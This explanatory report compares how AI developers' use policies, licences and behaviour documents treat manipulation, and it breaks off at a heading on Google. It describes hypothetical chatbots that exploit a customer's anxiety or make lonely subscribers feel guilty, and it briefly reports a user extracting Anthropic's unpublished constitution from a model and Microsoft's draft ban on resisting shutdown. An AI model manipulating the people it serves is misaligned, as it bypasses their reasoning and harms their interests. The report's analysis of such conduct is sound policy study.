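# Rules for users and rules for the model: how AI developers' policies treat manipulation

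## The documents, whom they bind, and what counts as manipulation

Most of the rules that AI developers publish about their models concern what people may not do with them. Almost every large developer prohibits using a chatbot to write a deceptive message to someone else, but a chatbot that pressures its own user, for example by playing on the user's loneliness to prolong a conversation, may break no published rule. Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI (the developer of Grok, now part of SpaceX), OpenAI and Anthropic all publish rules for users. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish long documents on how their models should treat the people who talk to them.

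Policies on manipulation involve four parties. The developer trains the model, and the deployer builds a product on it, such as a shop's customer-service assistant. The user talks to the product. Third parties don't use it but are affected by its output, like a pensioner who receives a scam email. One company often fills two of these roles, as OpenAI does by training its models and running ChatGPT. A user who writes a scam with a chatbot's help wrongs a third party. If the chatbot pressures the user, the user is the one wronged, and the other party to the conversation is a model, which cannot agree to a contract.

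### Where a rule could stand

A use policy, which many developers call an acceptable-use or prohibited-use policy, lists what people may not do with a model. It is contractually binding because it is part of the terms of service, which everyone who opens an account or buys access agrees to. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), a study of 30 developers' policies, says developers usually penalize violations by limiting how many queries the user can make or banning the account. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can at least see violations, but close enforcement requires monitoring people's conversations, and users keep finding ways around the filters.

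Resale makes enforcement harder because a cloud company that offers models from many developers takes on a different list of prohibitions with each. Klyman found that Anthropic's list agreed with those of the six other developers on Amazon's cloud service in fewer than 60 per cent of categories. Large customers may also negotiate private contracts, and outsiders cannot tell how much these differ from the public policy.

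An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so its developer usually cannot monitor how people use it. The rules for its use are in a model licence, which binds whoever takes the model under it. Meta's Llama licences also require the user to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from the use. It is uncertain how much of this would hold up in court, because these are copyright licences and it is unclear whether copyright covers trained models. Companies will probably comply anyway, because their lawyers are cautious. Klyman counted slightly more prohibitions on average in the policies of open-weight developers (24.5) than in those of closed ones (20), and suggests one reason may be that developers lose little by adding a ban they cannot enforce against individuals.

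Other documents, called output guidelines, describe what a particular product should and should not produce. Google publishes guidelines like these for its Gemini app. They place no duty on the user. The developer implements them either by training the model to give the kind of answers that people prefer when they rate samples, or by using a separate classifier to block bad answers before the user sees them.

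A behaviour document is a published, stand-alone statement of how a developer intends its models to behave. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, McMullan and Frazier (2026) argue that an AI constitution must specify what the model should and should not do, have final authority over other instructions, and feed directly into training. They find that only two documents qualify, Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. They exclude Meta's use policy, Google's app guidelines and the system prompts that xAI publishes, though they concede that one could piece together something close to a constitution from Google's various papers. A behaviour document does not bind users. The developer trains and grades the model against it, and no independent body settles disputes over what a passage means.

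The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives from its developer or deployer before the user writes anything. It governs only one product, and another company building on the same model writes its own. Whoever controls the prompt can rewrite it at any time. It can also make a model use manipulative tactics, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) showed when they tested a Google model on volunteers in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

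Finally, a frontier safety framework binds the company that wrote it. It sets out how the company will detect and reduce severe risks from its most capable models, usually with thresholds at which the company promises extra safeguards or a halt. The company mostly enforces the framework itself. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit's assessment of AI companies, urged more than one developer to make its thresholds measurable. For one company, it was also unclear which internal body could stop a deployment independently of the executives.

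### Use rules and conduct rules

All these documents contain two kinds of rule. A use rule binds the person or company using the model. A conduct rule states how the model itself should behave, whoever is using it. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask whose behaviour would break the rule. "Do not use our services to impersonate others" is a use rule, and "the assistant should not flatter users to win their agreement" is a conduct rule. Klyman makes the same distinction between acceptable-use policies and what he calls model behaviour policies. As an example of how the two can differ, he notes that many developers train their models to be polite but do not forbid users to generate rude text.

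The distinction between rules for users and rules for the model is less clear in training, because developers often train the model to refuse requests that break their use rules, such as requests for malware or a scam. But this training applies only when the user asks for something forbidden. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a divorce has requested nothing wrong, so the refusal training doesn't apply, even if the chatbot gives the advice in a manipulative way.

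A use rule can protect the user in one situation, when another business deploys the developer's model. If a policy forbids customers from building manipulative products, a companion app whose system prompt tells the model to exploit lonely subscribers is in breach, and the developer can cut it off. But when the developer runs the chatbot itself, there is no business customer to whom the rule applies. And when the manipulation came from training rather than anyone's instructions, it is hard to identify any *use* that broke the rule.

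### Manipulation, deception, persuasion and coercion

Whether a chatbot has manipulated someone depends on how manipulation is defined. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, drew on the philosophical literature to produce the most developed definition in this field, in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). Akbulut and colleagues adopted it in 2026 as the basis for testing Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Under this definition, coercion and persuasion are both forms of influence. Persuasion is either rational persuasion or manipulation, and deception is a special case of manipulation.

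Take a bank's chatbot whose task is to move customers into a savings fund:

- **Rational persuasion** offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person free to weigh them. The chatbot sets out the fund's fees and its returns over ten years, bad years included.
- **Manipulation** gets round or weakens the person's reasoning instead of engaging it. The chatbot picks up that the customer is anxious and keeps returning to stories of people who ran out of money in old age, until she agrees.
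- **Deception** deliberately causes a false belief. The chatbot states that the government guarantees the fund, which it does not.
- **Coercion** removes the choice. The chatbot threatens to freeze the customer's account unless she transfers the money.

Every story in the second case may be true, so a rule that bans only false statements would miss much manipulation.

El-Sayed and colleagues define an output as manipulative if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It must do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information. And it must be likely to subvert or degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making. The attempt need not succeed. The slightly different 2026 version describes manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing a person's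 capacity to reason, though "deliberately" is an awkward word to apply to a language model. It also distinguishes manipulation from nudging (changing how options appear, for instance by choosing the default), whereas the 2024 paper listed defaults and decoy options among the mechanisms that can contribute to harmful persuasion.

That list of mechanisms is useful because it includes behaviour that nobody would call lying. A model can build trust through flattery, through human-like cues such as talk of feelings, or through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The list also includes personalisation and more obvious tactics such as threats, gaslighting and pressure to conform. The paper does not treat all of these as equally suspect. Personalisation does little harm in itself, since a good argument ought to fit the person who hears it, but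 it makes fearmongering more effective against someone prone to anxiety. The evidence behind the list is uneven. Much of it comes from research on robots, older software and human persuaders, and the paper presents some items, such as a model pretending to share the user's interests, as hypotheses.

They also admit that the boundary is hard to draw in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Long conversations with a chatbot could easily mix the two as well. If a rule simply forbids manipulation, someone still has to decide how much of it a mixed conversation can contain before it breaks the rule.

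The same account separates two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs when someone bypasses or exploits another person's reasoning, which wrongs that person whatever happens next. Outcome harm is a harmful result, such as lost money, an injury or an eating disorder. On this view, manipulation always involves process harm and may also lead to outcome harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm, but it can still lead to outcome harm. For example, a chatbot might give a parent excellent reasons to serve a nutritious meal to a child who has an undiagnosed allergy to one of the ingredients.

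In 2024 El-Sayed and colleagues observed that companies had concentrated on outcomes. The Anthropic, Google and OpenAI policies they cited aimed to stop people generating content such as encouragement to self-harm. They thought this worked well for clear cases but objected that outcomes vary from person to person. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. The process of manipulation is easier to agree on and act on. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, a developer can also observe a model's tactics before release, whereas the consequences for real users come later.

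The philosophers on whom both papers rely hold only that manipulation is wrong *other things being equal*, so a strong enough reason could justify it, and significant harm is part of the test in European law. Still, the distinction explains a lot about where rules end up. A use rule can cover scams or disinformation because a person makes them and sends them into the world. Process harm to the user happens inside the conversation, so a rule against it has to be about how the model talks.

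### How the use policy became the standard document

Use policies are much older than chatbots. Libraries, schools and employers wrote them for shared computers, and websites and social media companies put them into their terms of service. These policies addressed dangers posed by users, and AI developers adopted the same kind of policy. In 2022 OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs jointly recommended that organisations publish usage guidelines prohibiting material harm. Their examples were spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign), which are all things that people do to other people.

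Klyman's web post, also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, describes how Stanford researchers catalogued the policies of ten leading developers in 2023 for the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they make public. All ten disclosed which uses they permitted, restricted and prohibited. Only three disclosed how they enforced the rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

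A later count, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies and again found that every one disclosed its prohibited uses. It dropped the question about justifying enforcement to users, so the earlier figure of two in ten can't be updated. It kept the question about the enforcement process and added others, including on enforcement statistics and differences between regions. Only Anthropic earned all five points available for use policies. Meta scored lowest, with the two points that every company received for stating who may use its model and for what, and none for enforcement. The document OpenAI published with GPT-4 described reviewers, automated classifiers, warnings and bans, but the one for its later o3 model gave far less detail on enforcement.

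The 2025 index also scores disclosure about the model's own behaviour. Companies averaged 67 per cent, almost level with the 69 per cent for use policies, but only one of the four points is for stating which behaviours the developer permits, restricts and prohibits. The others are for describing the desired style of response, publishing a default system prompt, and letting users see the text a model generates on the way to its answer. Meta scored three out of four even though Wan and colleagues found that it had disclosed permitted and prohibited behaviours for Llama 2 but no longer did so for Llama 4. OpenAI and xAI also scored three, and Mistral scored none. A company can score well without having published anything about manipulation, so the scores cannot replace reading the policies themselves.

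## What the use policies forbid people to do

Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI each deal with deception in a few lines of a longer list, most of which concerns crime, violence, sexual content and attacks on the company's own systems. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last changed on 17 December 2024, is the oldest of the four texts. It forbids "misinformation, misrepresentation, or misleading activities" under its final heading and gives five examples: fraud, scams and other deceptive actions; undisclosed impersonation; misleading claims of expertise in fields such as health or law; misleading claims about government, democratic processes or harmful health practices; and passing off generated content as purely human work. All but the fraud example apply only if the user acts "in order to deceive".

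Under Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, users of the open-weight model agree not to "intentionally deceive or mislead others" with it, or to let anyone else do so. Meta's six examples are fraud and disinformation, defamation, spam, impersonation without consent or legal right, presenting the model's output as human-made, and fake engagement such as invented reviews.

Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), in effect since 28 November 2025, has one rule against fraud and another against misinformation. Fraud includes phishing, financial scams, impersonation and "misrepresentation of facts and data", and Mistral sets no condition about the user's intent. The misinformation rule covers content that is "deliberately misleading, false, or intended to deceive others", such as false information about health or current events.

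xAI's rules are more scattered. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which took effect on 14 August 2026 under the company's new name, forbids defrauding, scamming and phishing in one place, "deceptively impersonating a real person" in another, and forging or misrepresenting documents, credentials and endorsements in a third. A further clause forbids "misleading others or not being transparent regarding your use of AI". That could be a general ban on misleading people, or it could cover only misleading them about the use of AI. The examples (phishing, fake accounts, and services that hide who really provides them) all concern identity or origin, which favours the narrower reading.

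The table compares these clauses with those in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates Anthropic's policy to 12 November 2026.

| Policy | Verb | Object | State of mind required | Examples listed | Sanction in the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, December 2024 | "engage in" misleading activities | None named | "in order to deceive", in four of five examples | Fraud, impersonation, false expertise, misleading political or health claims, hiding AI origin | None |
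| Meta, Llama 4 | "deceive or mislead" | "others" | "intentionally" | Fraud and disinformation, defamation, spam, impersonation, hiding AI origin, fake engagement | None |
| Mistral AI, November 2025 | "generate" misleading content; "engage in" fraud | "others" | "deliberately" or "intended" for misinformation; none for fraud | False news, health or science claims, harmful conspiracy theories, phishing, scams, impersonation | Suspension or termination; report to authorities |
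| SpaceXSI, August 2026 | "defrauding", "scamming", "misleading", "impersonating" | "others"; "a real person" | None stated, though impersonation must be deceptive | Phishing, fake accounts, forged documents, disguised services | Action up to suspension or termination |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | "manipulate or deceive"; "exploit" | "people"; "people's vulnerabilities" | None | Academic dishonesty, fraud, scams, spam, impersonation, political campaigning, unreviewed high-stakes automation | Loss of access or other penalties |
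| Anthropic, November 2026 | "deploy, develop, or support" a manipulative product | Behaviour and decision-making | None in this clause | None for this clause | Warning, throttling, limits, suspension or termination |

### Four policies without a ban on manipulating people

The use policies of Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI all ban deception, fraud and impersonation in some form, but none of them mentions manipulating a person. The common summary that every large developer forbids people to deceive or manipulate others with its models is therefore wrong about manipulation for these four.

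The word "manipulating" appears in two of the policies. Google uses it in a rule against getting round safety filters, where the example is "manipulating the model to contravene our policies". SpaceXSI forbids users from "manipulating" its service, in a list with copying, reselling and decompiling. Both clauses protect the developer's product from its users. The Llama 4 and Mistral policies don't contain the word.

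A ban on fraud already covers some of the worst cases of manipulation, because deception is a form of manipulation under the definition El-Sayed and colleagues use. Google, Meta and Mistral also prohibit threats, intimidation or harassment in various wordings, which covers much coercion. These bans don't cover manipulation through true statements.

Suppose a man wants his widowed mother to sign her house over to him. He asks a chatbot for a series of messages that dwell on her fear of dying in a care home, and times them for the anniversary of his father's death. Every sentence is accurate, he writes under his own name, and he threatens nothing. He does not seem to have broken any clause in Google's section on misleading activities. Meta's Llama policy might apply if the messages gave his mother a wrong idea of her options, because a selection of true facts can still "mislead". SpaceXSI has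 general bans on harmful or abusive activity, and Google has one on violating the rights of others. An enforcement team could probably apply one of these bans, but a user could not tell from reading the policies whether such messages were allowed.

The exact wording of a use policy affects more than the account holder, because developers reuse their policy categories when they build models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse certain requests and also removed some content that violated its usage policies from the training data. Developers may still address a category in training if their policy omits it, but the policy doesn't require them to.

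### What OpenAI and Anthropic add

OpenAI does forbid manipulation by name. Under the heading "Empower people", its policy bars people from using its services "to manipulate or deceive people" or "to exploit people's vulnerabilities". The clause has no condition about intent, and it lists manipulation separately from deception, so manipulating someone with true statements also breaks it. The son's messages to his mother would clearly violate this rule.

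OpenAI doesn't define manipulation, and its examples are little help: academic dishonesty, deceit and fraud, political campaigning and lobbying, election interference, and the automation of high-stakes decisions without human review. Someone designing a companion app or a sales assistant can't tell from the policy where energetic persuasion becomes manipulation. In politics, OpenAI avoids the question by banning campaigning and lobbying altogether, so an honest leaflet full of good arguments violates the policy as much as a dishonest one. A total ban is much easier to apply, but it also prohibits a good deal of rational persuasion.

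Some of OpenAI's narrower rules also limit what a customer's chatbot may do to the person using it. For instance, a business may not state or imply that its AI holds professional credentials, and nobody may use the service to shame minors about their bodies.

Anthropic's main clause forbids customers to deploy, develop or support products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques to distort behavior by impairing decision-making". This is close to El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation by its mechanism, since the test is what happens to the person's decision-making. However, a violation requires both such a technique and a distortion of behaviour, and the distortion is difficult to show from a system prompt alone.

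A man writing to his mother isn't deploying a product, so a different clause would apply to him. Anthropic also forbids "deceptive or abusive practices that exploit individuals", including on the basis of age, disability or a social or economic situation. The examples given are all commercial (pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection), but the wording is broad enough to cover a family dispute over a house. Another clause covers products that use deceptive techniques intended to cause emotional harm. Anthropic uses the verb "manipulate" for a different practice, seeding search engines and AI systems with sources that disguise their origin.

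Anthropic's and OpenAI's use policies apply to the people who use their products, not to the behaviour of their chatbots. Anthropic defines "users" as anyone who submits inputs to its products, and OpenAI's list governs "your use" of its services.

The clauses ConductAtlas quotes from other companies also focus on fraud and deception. Amazon addresses attempts to defraud or to misrepresent oneself, Cohere prohibits fraud alongside violence and hate speech, and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, forbids users to deceive, defraud or intentionally mislead anyone with its images.

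### What the revisions changed

xAI's policy has changed the most. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), effective 2 January 2025, was about a page long and did not contain the word "manipulate". It told users not to mislead people about "the nature and source of Outputs, including images", and to disclose their use of AI and its "potential limitations" where applicable.

By August 2026 the policy had grown several times over. SpaceXSI had added rules on jailbreaking, on copying the model's abilities into a rival system, on undressing real people in images, on forged documents and on high-stakes automated decisions. The expansion also added the ban on manipulating the service. The sentence on the nature and source of outputs was gone, partly replaced by the narrower clause on transparency about AI use. Nothing replaced the duty to disclose limitations. The heading "Respect guardrails and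 don't mislead" remained, but the only rule left under it concerned circumventing safeguards. So xAI neither added nor removed a rule against manipulating people, but it dropped a duty that might have helped people judge the AI-written material they received.

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and its Llama 4 policy have the same deception clause, with the same six examples, and differ there only in the model's name. The Llama 4 policy adds bans on circumventing safety measures and on connecting the model to third-party tools designed for unlawful purposes.

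OpenAI's clause on manipulation predates the latest revision of its usage policies. ConductAtlas holds a copy of the previous version, which already contains the words "manipulate or deceive people". OpenAI's summary of the changes, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), covers the training of competing models, protections for teenagers, high-stakes uses, national security and intermediaries that resell access. Anthropic also emphasized subjects other than manipulation when it announced a revision that took effect in September 2025. It explained that AI agents had brought new risks of malware and cyberattack, and it added a section on them (Anthropic, 2025). Developers revise these documents often, but mostly in response to new technical abilities, competitors and governments.

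A change in procedure may be more important for manipulation. OpenAI's changelog, which goes back to 2021, shows that until October 2022 builders had to wait for the company to review and approve applications that used its models. OpenAI then dropped the wait and moved to what it called "an outcomes-based approach". In November 2022 it stopped requiring builders to register their applications and relied instead on automated and manual monitoring for violations.

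A reviewer who reads the design of a companion app before launch can ask why it sends a message that sounds hurt whenever a subscriber tries to leave. Monitoring has to find the same pattern across a very large number of conversations, each of which may look harmless by itself. The old review was slow, and nothing in the changelog shows that it ever caught such a product, but it at least happened at the right stage to look for one. Cohere does require developers to outline their use case and get it approved, according to ConductAtlas.

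### Which terms cover Meta's newest models

The Llama 4 policy is no longer a guide to everything Meta offers. The home page of Meta's developer site, *Your next build starts with Muse*, leads with a newer family of models called Muse. Llama 3 and Llama 4 remain available, but the terms depend on which model a person uses and how they get it.

Businesses use Muse Spark 1.3, the main model in the family, through the Meta Model API, a service that runs the model on Meta's computers and returns its answers. ConductAtlas has compared the service's terms as they stood on 8 July and 5 August 2026. The terms incorporate the Model API Acceptable Use Policy, a separate document from the Llama policy, which they do not use. The Llama 4 clause on deception is therefore not the rule for Muse Spark.

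Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that people can download, has simpler terms. Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, as Hugging Face (2026), the main site for sharing open models, announced on 10 August 2026. This standard open-source licence was written for ordinary software and contains no list of forbidden uses. Unless Meta attaches a separate policy, people who download Muse Glimmer make no promise about deceiving others, whereas those who download the older Llama 4 do. Meta could still describe unsuitable uses in a model card, the information sheet published with a model. But model cards are not enforceable contracts, as Klyman points out, and developers don't usually refer to them in their licences.

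Consumers who talk to Meta's own assistant come under a third set of terms, the Meta AI Terms. Anyone who uses Meta's AI products accepts them along with Meta's general terms, according to ConductAtlas's (2026) record of the general terms from September 2026.

Somantix Ledger, a small newsletter, reported in *Meta Adjusts Global AI Terms* (2026) that Meta had deleted six prohibitions, all following the wording of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, from the global version of these consumer terms. The next issue, *Vol26, Issue 12 Smaller Changes*, reported that Meta had split the terms by region and put six such prohibitions into its global use policy. The deletion may therefore have been brief, or part of a reorganisation. The six prohibitions dealt with matters such as social scoring, predictive policing and facial recognition. They did not include Article 5's prohibitions on certain manipulative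 techniques and on exploiting vulnerable people.

### Duties passed to the companies in between

When a business builds a product on a developer's model, the developer usually makes the business responsible for the product. These duties vary in whom they protect.

One line of the Llama policy protects the person talking to the model. Meta forbids deployers to "fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers of your AI system". This is the closest any of the four policies comes to addressing a model's influence on its own user. If a company had tested its Llama-based companion and found that it made lonely customers feel guilty for logging off, the clause would seem to require a warning. But the clause requires only disclosure, so the company could give the warning and leave the behaviour unchanged. Because the duty covers only "known" dangers, a deployer that has never tested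 for manipulation has nothing to disclose.

Anthropic requires every consumer-facing chatbot built on Claude to make clear that it is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the product's interface. It also holds customers responsible for the agents they deploy, including what those agents do through browsers and other tools. A business whose sales agent deceived shoppers could not excuse itself by saying it had never told the agent to lie.

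xAI's terms for businesses run the other way. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for enterprise customers, updated on 27 October, a customer must hold its own users to terms "no less protective of SpaceXSI and the Services" than xAI's. The party these terms protect is the developer. There is no contract between xAI and the end user, and the customer is liable for everything its end users do.

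Meta's terms for the Model API are similar. The business must require its users to follow Meta's terms and is responsible if they don't. Under the August text compared by ConductAtlas, it must also defend Meta against third-party claims that arise from its product, except to the extent that a claim "arises solely from Meta's provision of the Services". If a subscriber sued over manipulation by a companion app built on Muse Spark, it would be difficult to show that the claim arose solely from Meta's side, because Meta trained the model but the app's maker wrote the system prompt. The app's maker would probably have to bear the cost. Google also tells developers who build on its models that they are responsible for knowing their users.

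Consumers use Grok without a business in between, and xAI passes responsibility directly to them. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for individuals define "User Content" as both what a person types and what Grok replies. The user is responsible for all of it, including any "consequences, costs, or liabilities", and xAI disclaims responsibility. This makes sense when someone asks Grok to write a defamatory article and then publishes it. But if Grok talked a user into a bad decision, the same term would make the user responsible for the words Grok used to persuade them. A court may not enforce the term in full, but it is written as if any harm starts with the user.

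### How far enforcement reaches

A developer that runs the model itself can enforce its policy directly. xAI may monitor business customers' use and, if it reasonably believes that someone has broken the rules, throttle or block particular inputs and outputs without notice. Before suspending a customer for a material breach, it must normally allow at least two business days to fix the problem, except in urgent or illegal cases. Individual users can lose their accounts without notice, but they can appeal by email. OpenAI also offers appeals, and Anthropic tells users that a blocked answer does not by itself mean they have violated the policy. Google's policy lists no sanctions, and it allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm.

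These powers depend on access to the conversation. xAI sells a "zero data retention" version of its service, which deletes everything within an hour of completing a request and keeps no logs, even for safety purposes. The company could still block an output as the model produced it, but it would have no record to examine for patterns that emerge over weeks, such as a chatbot gradually encouraging someone to depend on it. Customers have good reasons to want this privacy, especially in medicine and law.

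The sanctions also suit only cases in which the user is the wrongdoer. Suspending an account stops a scammer, at least until the scammer opens another. If the chatbot has manipulated the account holder, suspension penalizes the person who was harmed.

Which policy applies can depend on where someone uses the product. SpaceXSI notes that the individual terms do not apply to people who use Grok inside the social network X, who must accept X's terms instead. Google's policy applies only to products and services that refer to it.

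Mistral sets the clearest limit on where its policy applies. The policy covers Le Chat, its chatbot, and Mistral AI Studio, its platform for developers. It "does not apply" to products running on a customer's or partner's infrastructure, or to the company's open-source models. A user who writes a fake health story in Le Chat breaks the policy and can lose the account, but the policy doesn't cover the same story written with a Mistral model on a laptop, although a licence or the law might. This exclusion is large, because Mistral offers many of its models for download. Mistral is also being fairly candid, since it has no account to suspend in such cases.

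Meta made the opposite choice with Llama 4, whose ban on deceiving others applies to downloaded copies of the model. People can report violations to Meta by email, but the recipient of a deceptive message will rarely know which model produced it. Even when Meta identifies the violator, it can't switch off a copy already on that person's computer. It would have to rely on the licence and, ultimately, on a court.

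## What developers publish about the model's own conduct

Conduct rules set out how a chatbot should treat the person it is talking to, which rules for users do not cover. Developers who publish conduct rules put them in behaviour documents, output guidelines or system prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic include clauses on manipulation in theirs. Google, xAI, Meta and Mistral have published much less about how their models may influence people, though they may still have considered the matter.

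### The clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026, when the company reorganized it around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Protection against manipulation comes mainly from honesty and agency. According to Newsroom America's summary of the announcement, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI wants the model to strengthen people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". By default, the model should approach questions objectively. A user or developer can tell it to argue for one side, but it shouldn't pick a side because it guesses that's what the person wants to hear.

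Another passage covers manipulation intended to benefit the user. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's example of someone about to send an angry email. GPT may point out that the person could regret it, but may not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. So GPT shouldn't exaggerate the likely consequences to stop the email, even if the user would be better off. A rule that only prohibited harming users would not cover this sort of manipulation. OpenAI had defended the same restraint in March 2026 in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, arguing that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

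Earlier versions of the Model Spec dealt with more specific situations. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, OpenAI said it wanted models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". The version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), added a section called "respect real-world ties". According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the model should support the user's relationships with other people and discourage dependence on itself, particularly where loneliness or emotional intimacy is involved. A chatbot that played on loneliness to prolong a conversation would break this rule. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August 2026 the company clarified its principles on how the model should relate to teenagers. Mowshowitz compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and practice,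 so these protections probably survive in some form, though OpenAI moved and reworded a good deal.

OpenAI's only "red line" (a commitment that no instruction can override) on manipulation concerns how its models are used. The company commits not to let them "be used for targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy, according to the wording reposted on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. Mowshowitz reports that the red lines did not change in October. This commitment most naturally covers a government or company that uses a model to manipulate a population. It fits less well when a model has learned in training to manipulate people and nobody is using it for that purpose. For that case, OpenAI relies on its weaker rules about objectivity and agency.

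Anthropic addresses manipulation more directly in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their rational agency, and it may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. Claude should not flatter or try to maximize engagement or reliance for its own sake. A deployer can restrict what Claude does but cannot have it manipulate users against their interests through false urgency, emotional exploitation or threats. Persuasive writing and role-play that the user has asked for do not count as lying, so the honesty rules allow a user to request a one-sided speech.

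The bank's chatbot, which keeps returning to true but frightening stories about poverty in old age, would fail the disclosure test because it could hardly tell the customer that it had noticed her anxiety and was using it to sell her a fund. OpenAI's rules would also prohibit this, though less directly, because it weakens her ability to choose for herself.

The two documents also differ in how much they leave open to change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can alter, with firm limits only where people need protection. A user who explicitly asks for uncritical praise of a poem can presumably get it. Before the October revision, McMullan and Frazier found that OpenAI allowed its models some white lies, while Anthropic forbade almost all of them. They compare OpenAI's document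 to case law because it pairs principles with sample prompts and acceptable answers, whereas Anthropic mostly explains why a value matters. Examples should help most with conversations that mix acceptable and manipulative conduct, such as when the fitness coach gives good evidence and shames the client in the same session. But Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have overdetermined answers and teach the model little about hard cases.

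Neither document describes how the models reliably behave. OpenAI itself concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Two searches and a newcomer

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for a detailed specification of intended behaviour from eight developers. It found none from six of them: Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It didn't assess Mistral.

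OpenAI did best, with a rulebook of about 28,000 words. In November 2025, Anthropic's public constitution was still a list of 58 principles from May 2023, drawn from sources as different as the UN's Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The institute could not tell whether Anthropic still used it, and noted that the technical report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described no set of rules guiding the model's behaviour. Anthropic was already working with a much longer, unpublished text. Within weeks a user extracted a large part of it from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic confirmed that it had trained the model on the document. Anthropic published the finished version in January 2026.

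Only Anthropic and OpenAI passed McMullan and Frazier's stricter test in August 2026. Two separate searches nine months apart therefore had the same result for Google, Meta and xAI. But both searches were for a type of document rather than a rule on manipulation, so a developer could pass either test without mentioning manipulation, or fail both and still have a useful sentence about it on another page.

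On 14 September 2026, Microsoft released a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for MAI, its own family of models, and invited comments for six weeks. The draft is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). The provisions that drew the most attention concern human control. An MAI model must never resist correction or shutdown, and it must fail any task it can complete only by seriously violating the code.

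Microsoft had not settled some of the questions most closely related to manipulation. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the company wanted views on whether an AI should respect a user's boundaries and how it should deal with someone in a sensitive state (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026). The second question matters here because a person in a sensitive state is easier to manipulate and may also need more emotional warmth.

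Microsoft's draft is not yet a working behaviour document. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, points out that Microsoft is not yet training on it and plans a revised version towards the end of the year, to guide development from 2027. The code also doesn't cover other companies' models just because Microsoft hosts them, so someone using a Microsoft product would need to know which model was answering to tell whether the code applied. Hennis, who advises companies that buy AI, recommends treating the code "as evidence, not as a control".

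### Four explanations for a missing rule

When a developer has published no rule on manipulation by its model, there are at least four possible explanations.

- **No rule exists.** Nobody at the company has decided what the model should do, and its behaviour depends on whatever training happened to reward.
- **The company has a rule but hasn't published it.** The rule might be in instructions to the people who rate sample answers, or in an internal checklist for launches. Anthropic was in this position in late 2025.
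- **A broader rule covers the case.** A requirement of honesty, for instance, forbids the model to lie to its user, and the developer may consider that sufficient.
- **The developer has left the matter to others.** It supplies a model, and the businesses or individuals who use it decide how it should talk.

More than one explanation can apply to the same company. The difference between them matters to users and regulators. An unpublished rule may still protect people, though outsiders can't check it, while a rule against lying protects them only from deception.

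The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes it more likely that developers have rules for their models that they don't publish. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a report on each model the chapter covers. The Future of Life Institute notes that the report must specify the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt. The reports go to the EU's AI Office, and developers need not publish them in full. Google, Mistral and xAI signed the chapter in 2025, and Meta declined. The three signatories have therefore probably had to write down how they intend some of their models to behave. Their specifications may still omit manipulation, because the code's requirement to state principles is worded generally.

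### Google

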